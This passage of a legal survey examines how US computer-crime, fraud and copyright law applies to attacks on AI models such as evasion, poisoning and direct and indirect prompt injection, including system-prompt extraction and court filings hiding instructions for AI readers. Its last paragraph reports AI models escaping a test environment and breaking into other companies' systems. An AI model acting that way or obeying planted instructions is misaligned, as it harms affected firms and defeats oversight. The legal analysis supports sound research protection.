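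Barrett wrote in passing that the CFAA's definitions of "damage" and "loss", which determine what a victim can sue for, focus on "technological harms" such as corrupted files. The remark supports the table's "no" for evasion and makes its "yes" for reprogramming look more doubtful. Some judges have since used the remark to dismiss lawsuits in which a company had spent money only on investigators and lawyers, but Xiao and colleagues say courts are divided about this.

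### What can close a gate

The narrow reading in the table requires a technical barrier, but the Court did not go that far. In the opinion's eighth footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count or whether "limits contained in contracts or policies" count too. Schneier, in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, thought the ruling would benefit security researchers. But he and a commentator on the legal site Lawfare found the footnote confusing, because the Court seemed to have just answered that question. Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, read the opinion as a whole to mean that a company cannot easily create a crime by wording its terms cleverly.

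The footnote matters less for terms that restrict a customer's purpose than for terms that restrict who may use the service. A rule that customers may not use a model's answers to train a competitor restricts their purpose, so after *Van Buren* breaking it should not violate the access provision. A rule that bars competitors, or people in a certain country, from using the service at all is more like a closed gate, even if no software enforces it. Someone who signs up under a false name despite such a ban has a weaker defense than an ordinary customer who copies a model. Some of the distillers Anthropic complained about are in this position.

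In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the idea of gates to hiQ's scraping of public LinkedIn profiles. The court thought the CFAA probably did not forbid this, because anyone could view the pages. In a passage that Xiao and colleagues quote, it added that companies in LinkedIn's position might still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or several other wrongs. The decision helps a researcher who studies a model on an open web page. It applies less clearly to the customer in the table, who needs an account and could lose it.

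In 2026, the same court ruled on Amazon's attempt to use the CFAA against Perplexity's AI-assisted web browser. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF*, welcomed the court's reading of the law as a sensible technical one.

### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department's *9-48.000*, the CFAA section of its manual for prosecutors, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make people or products safer. Looking for flaws to extort a company does not qualify.

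The policy also answers much of the question the footnote left open. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if computer code or configuration divides the system into separate areas, and only if the person entered an area that was completely off limits to them. They may not bring a case solely because someone broke the terms of a public web service. The main exception is that if a company withdraws permission in a clear cease-and-desist letter, and the researcher understands it, the department will treat any later access as unauthorized. A company that dislikes a study can therefore still put the researcher at legal risk by sending such a letter.

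These rules about gates do not apply to section 1030(a)(5)(A), but the instruction on good-faith research covers every CFAA charge, so it could help someone who poisons a model in order to expose a weakness. A researcher who used an isolated copy could rely on the instruction more easily, since poisoning a live system could harm its other users.

The policy was still in the manual in 2026 with its 2022 wording. But it is guidance that the department can change, and it gives defendants no rights in court. The law firm Jenner & Block warned in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that the policy does not affect private lawsuits or state hacking laws. Researchers interviewed for a later Lawfare article doubted that their recent gains would last, since many of those gains depend on informal decisions or guidance of this kind.

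It is also unclear how much AI research counts as security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI, then wrote a voluntary framework under which companies promise not to take legal action against researchers. Racial bias in a lending model, for example, may not be a security flaw. If it isn't, the credit auditor would have to rely on the separate rule against charging people for breaking terms of service.

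### Advice for researchers, and the remaining risk of fraud

Albert and the computer scientist Sunoo Park also wrote *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, which the Cyberlaw Clinic published with EFF. According to the 2024 version, researchers do not violate the CFAA if they access only their own devices, or if everything they access on other people's devices is public or open to them through their own valid credentials.

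Xiao and colleagues broadly agree that *Van Buren* reduced the danger, although they call the CFAA's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question". They worry more about fraud. They had planned to test commercial age verification systems with people who wore simple disguises and used various ID cards. A legal clinic helped them make sure they would never gain unauthorized access, but they would still have had to show the systems false information.

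Federal wire fraud requires a significant deception, an intent to defraud, an interstate communication and a scheme that would deprive someone of money or property. Researchers who make no money may still be at risk, because the Supreme Court has held that confidential business information can be property. Prosecutors have also treated deceiving a computer as fraud. They charged the activist Aaron Swartz with wire fraud partly because he disguised his computer's network address while downloading articles from the academic database JSTOR. But one appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover reporters because their only scheme was to expose bad practices.

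Evasion, the only attack in the table with three "no" entries, is particularly exposed to this risk because it works by giving a system misleading input. Xiao and colleagues advise researchers to get permission where they can, use no more deception than necessary, and pay the normal price for any service they test. They also suggest building a closed test environment that reveals only whether the trick would have worked, so the researcher never obtains anything of value.

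## Prompt injection, copy protection law and the first lawsuits, 2023–2026

The 2020 table of attacks was based on a service such as image recognition. By 2023 attention had moved to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, and to prompt injection, an attack that uses text to make a language model act against its developer's instructions. The attacker can type the text in (direct injection) or plant it in a web page, email or other document that the model will read while working for somebody else (indirect injection).

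Siva Kumar and Penney examined the legal risks of these attacks in *Ignore the Law* (2023) and returned to them with Albert in 2024. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, which the three wrote together, concluded that there is a reasonable but not definitive case that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when a researcher does it in good faith.

Companies had already begun to call such prompts hacking. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts". OpenAI did not bring a claim under the CFAA, but researchers who test chatbots also use deceptive prompts.

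### Four kinds of injection

The paper divides prompt injections into direct and indirect, and separates those that only retrieve information from those that also harm the system, for example by interrupting the service or corrupting the answers other people get. The table gives the paper's view of each type when the attacker already has permission to use the model, as anyone with a ChatGPT account does.

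| Injection | Access provision | Damage provision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, only retrieves information | Plausible but unclear | Unlikely |
| Indirect, only retrieves information | Less likely | Unlikely |
| Direct, also harms the system | Possible but unclear | Likely if it disrupts the service or affects other users |
| Indirect, also harms the system | Uncertain | Possible, but intent is a problem |

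People who get past a login to reach a model without any permission face much greater legal risk, and they almost certainly violate the access provision if they retrieve anything. Good intentions do not help them, because a prosecutor need only show that they meant to get in. They can remove the risk only by getting the owner's consent beforehand.

### What counts as an area

For an ordinary customer, the answer depends on what counts as an off-limits area of a computer under *Van Buren*. The Supreme Court's examples were files, folders and databases, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of a folder.

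A commercial chatbot typically handles a message in several steps. A filter screens the message, and the software then combines it with the system prompt, which contains hidden instructions on how the model should respond. The model writes an answer, and a second filter checks it. The customer sees only the text box and the final answer. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether the text box, the system prompt and the model are separate areas or parts of one, and find two conflicting answers in the Court's opinion.

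One passage describes a person "entering" an area that their permission does not cover. If the CFAA requires entry, a customer who only types into the box has not exceeded their permission, whatever the model reveals. The authors compare this customer to a thief who learns a secret without entering the house, by talking through a closed door and fooling the person inside. Hackers often trick people this way, and the authors note that the legal risks of doing so rarely come from the CFAA.

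Another passage mentions only obtaining information "located in particular areas of the computer" that are off limits. On this reading, a customer who gets a model to disclose its system prompt may be liable even without entering those areas. Liability would then depend largely on what puts information off limits, a question the Court left open in its eighth footnote. It might take a login, or a simple safety filter or even a sentence in the terms of service might be enough.

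The comparison with the thief has a weakness, because a reading of the CFAA that excuses the thief would seem to excuse SQL injection as well. In SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, the attacker sends commands through an ordinary web form and the database returns records it should have withheld. Like the thief, this attacker stays where they are allowed to be, yet Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, calls the attack "unauthorized and illegal".

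The other reading is also limited by the word "located". A system prompt is a stored text, much like a file. Bomb-making instructions that a model composes on request are not located anywhere until the model writes them. Private training data falls in between, since a model holds no ordinary copy of it but can sometimes reproduce it. The argument for liability is therefore strongest for system prompts and weakest for the forbidden content that safety filters are meant to block. The paper treats all of these as retrieving information, and its answer would have been more useful if it had separated the three cases.

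They also suggest that more people would be liable if a language model is just a powerful database with no separate areas. It seems more likely that fewer would be, because a customer who may use the only area has no off-limits area to enter.

The Justice Department's 2022 policy restricts federal prosecutors more than the opinion might, because a filter that blocks only some requests is hard to describe as a completely closed area. Companies can still sue.

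### The argument that it is a crime

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, is more confident that prompt injection is illegal. Kilovaty (2024) argues in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* that a developer's content restrictions are code that separates what users may obtain from what they may not. He reasons that someone who deliberately gets around that code has passed through a closed gate, as in SQL injection. He adds that it makes little difference whether the information was already stored or the model generated it on the spot.

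Generated text may well count as information that the attacker obtained, but Kilovaty still has to show that it came from an area that was off limits. The comparison with SQL injection does not show this, because a database has separate records and a model's knowledge is not divided this way. Siva Kumar and colleagues similarly complain that he mentions the Court's language about areas but does not analyze how it applies to prompt injection.

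Kerr has argued that getting around code should be a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump". Kilovaty concedes that it is hard to say which of these a chatbot's restrictions are. Ordinary users can sometimes get past them by accident. He suggests that the law may need to pay more attention to the user's state of mind and to how dangerous the resulting content is. His later law review article, *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025), proposes ways of limiting prosecution to a small set of harmful injections.

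Such a limit would spare most researchers, but it is difficult to find in the current CFAA. The access provision covers obtaining off-limits information, whether or not it is dangerous. The information's value can turn a misdemeanor into a felony, and by that measure a company's valuable but harmless system prompt would be more serious than a bomb recipe. If the problem is dangerous content, a law about such content would address it more directly.

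### Damage and planted instructions

The damage provision does not depend on which areas of a computer a person may access. Courts have generally held that disclosing information, even confidential information, is not damage, so an injection that only retrieves information is unlikely to violate this provision.

The authors still see a risk in a related provision, section 1030(a)(5)(C), which applies to people who access a computer without any authorization. They describe it as covering "damage" or "loss", and suggest that a company could count the money it spent responding to a leak as loss. But the statute requires both damage and loss, so a leak that damages nothing should fall outside this provision as well.

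Courts have interpreted damage broadly when someone disrupts a system. In *Pulte Homes*, a union organized a flood of calls and emails that interfered with a company's ability to communicate. The Sixth Circuit held that anything that "weakens a sound computer system" or reduces the owner's ability to use it causes damage. A prompt injection that shuts down a chatbot for other customers, or makes it give them false information, would probably meet this standard.

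In 2020 the authors said that making a model do a different job damages it. They now say that it could be damage if it also affects other users, which is a better test. Under this test, an injection that changes only the attacker's own conversation would cause no damage. If other users do get bad answers, the cause may be hard to prove. Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't foresee, so a defendant could argue that the injection didn't cause those answers.

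Indirect injection raises a further problem because the attacker may never touch the model. An innocent person asks an AI assistant to read a page, and the assistant acts on instructions that someone else put there. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that the user is arguably the one who accesses the system and transmits the harmful text, without intending either. A prosecutor could call the user a mere conduit for the attacker, especially if the attacker planted text in data that a developer was bound to use for training. They consider this a novel theory that a court might not accept.

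The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity gives some support to an attacker who hijacks someone's AI assistant. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that when customers send Perplexity's AI agent to Amazon's site to carry out tasks, the customers, not Perplexity, access Amazon's computers. The attacker could argue that the hijacked assistant's owner likewise did the accessing. But unlike Perplexity's customers, who chose the agent's tasks, that owner never asked for what the assistant did.

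By 2026, Khanna, an undergraduate at Cornell, thought that indirect injection escaped the law altogether. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, he points out that the attacker writes only in their own document, which the agent is allowed to read, and the agent then uses permissions its owner gave it. The attack therefore succeeds without anyone bypassing an access restriction. Khanna wants Congress to extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorized system act outside its user's goals. He also wants companies that deploy agents to have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

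The gap is probably narrower than Khanna suggests and lies mainly in the access provision. The damage provision applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission" of harmful code or commands, and a person can cause a transmission without performing it. Someone who emails a virus also relies on the recipient to open it. Siva Kumar and colleagues themselves cite a court ruling that a company caused a transmission by placing cookies on people's computers. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the attacker intended damage, and an attacker who wanted only to steal information may not have caused any.

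Judges can also punish some injections without relying on hacking law. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man who had hidden instructions in his court filings telling any AI that read them to side with him. The judge applied the rule that people must file documents in good faith.

### Whether a prompt is speech

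A person accused of damaging a model could also invoke the First Amendment. Courts have held that it protects source code as speech, but they allow the government to regulate what code does more strictly than what it expresses. The authors thought courts might be more sympathetic to a prompt in plain English than to a program.

The closest case they found is *MBTA v. Anderson*. Students at MIT planned a talk at a hacking conference about how to ride Boston's subway for free, and the transit authority argued that giving the talk would violate the CFAA's damage provision. The students' lawyers at EFF replied that this reading would conflict with the First Amendment. At a hearing, the judge thought the transit authority was probably wrong, because "information" appears in the provision beside technical terms such as "program" and "code". The parties then settled, so there is no written opinion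 on the point. (The authors date the case to 2013, but its docket is from 2008.)

The case helps attackers less than it first appears to. The judge doubted that speaking to an audience counts as a transmission under the provision, whereas an attacker sends a prompt to a computer to make it do something. The authors acknowledge that one appeals court has denied protection to instructions that people were meant to follow mechanically, and that another court could see a prompt the same way. They still think that punishing someone for a plain English prompt would probably fail constitutional review, because the same rule could restrict protected speech. That seems optimistic for an attack that takes a service offline, but more reasonable for one that only produces an embarrassing answer.

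### The request for a copyright exemption

Besides the CFAA, people who test AI systems worry about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption already covered good-faith security research, but researchers feared it did not extend to studies of racial bias and other faults that are not security flaws.

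In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters including HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more generally, including discrimination and harmful synthetic images. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research.

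The opponents were an app industry association, a group of copyright owners and the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They complained that the exemption could cover almost any device containing AI, even a disc player. They also argued that the researchers had not identified a lock that blocked their work, and that the real obstacles were companies' terms of service, which a copyright exemption could not override.

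The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the request, largely on this last ground. The Office accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But it found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online services, and that the research was unlikely to involve Section 1201. It said Congress might wish to act. The final rule followed this advice, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported on October 25.

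The researchers did not get the exemption, but they gained much of what they wanted. According to a Hacking Policy Council analysis published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office stated that three common methods of red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it, do not bypass a lock under Section 1201. These are prompt injection, getting around limits on the number of queries, and opening a new account after a ban. An exemption would have lasted three years, whereas a finding that the law does not apply has no expiry date. However, a court could disagree with the Office, and researchers who break encryption to study bias may still be liable.

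The finding might also help a defendant in a CFAA case, who could argue that a safety filter does not control access to a computer any more than it controls access to a copyrighted work. The comparison is imperfect because Section 1201 covers access to copyrighted works and the CFAA covers access to computers, so an act can be lawful under one and illegal under the other.

The U.S. Copyright Office set a deadline of August 24, 2026 for petitions in the next round of exemptions, and published its proposals on October 28. It is now taking a first set of comments. Any existing exemptions it renews, which could include the one for security research, will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

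### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued its competitor Pathway under the CFAA, accusing it of using prompt injection to extract the system's prompt. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had offered its system to the public, and that a public interface has no gate to bypass.

This resembles the dispute over off-limits areas of a computer that Siva Kumar and colleagues had described a year earlier. Pathway's reply works well if the CFAA requires entry into such an area, since Pathway would have used only the input box that was open to it. It works less well if obtaining off-limits information is enough, because a company can invite the public to ask questions and still keep its system prompt private.

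OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025. It also sued Doximity and Veracity, and settled with Veracity. Other companies and researchers cannot tell from the withdrawal or the settlement which reading a court would choose.

### Protecting researchers

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 other AI experts proposed that companies offer a safe harbor protecting people who test their systems in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. More than 350 others signed an open letter with a similar message. Protection from suspension matters because losing an account can end a project even without a lawsuit, and the Copyright Office's refusal shows that an exemption from copyright law would not prevent this.

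Siva Kumar and colleagues support voluntary safe harbors, but also want Congress to narrow the CFAA. Grimmelmann (2024) recorded the same request in *GenLaw 2024*, his notes on their workshop talk. They argued at the Black Hat security conference that year that the legal question could go either way and that this was itself a reason for protection, according to the abstract in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*. The argument is persuasive even if one thinks a defendant would usually win, because researchers must decide whether to run a test before any judge has ruled on it.

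Progress has come mostly from voluntary measures, such as HackerOne's framework. After the copyright ruling, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that the Justice Department was exploring protections for people who disclose flaws in AI, but the department has not changed its charging policy since.

AI developers may now need to defend themselves under the CFAA too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during testing. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warns that a developer who disables a model's safeguards but leaves it connected to a network could be liable for recklessly causing damage, although that provision also requires intentional access. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2026), considers the CFAA harder to apply to an AI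 agent than to a person who knowingly breaks in.
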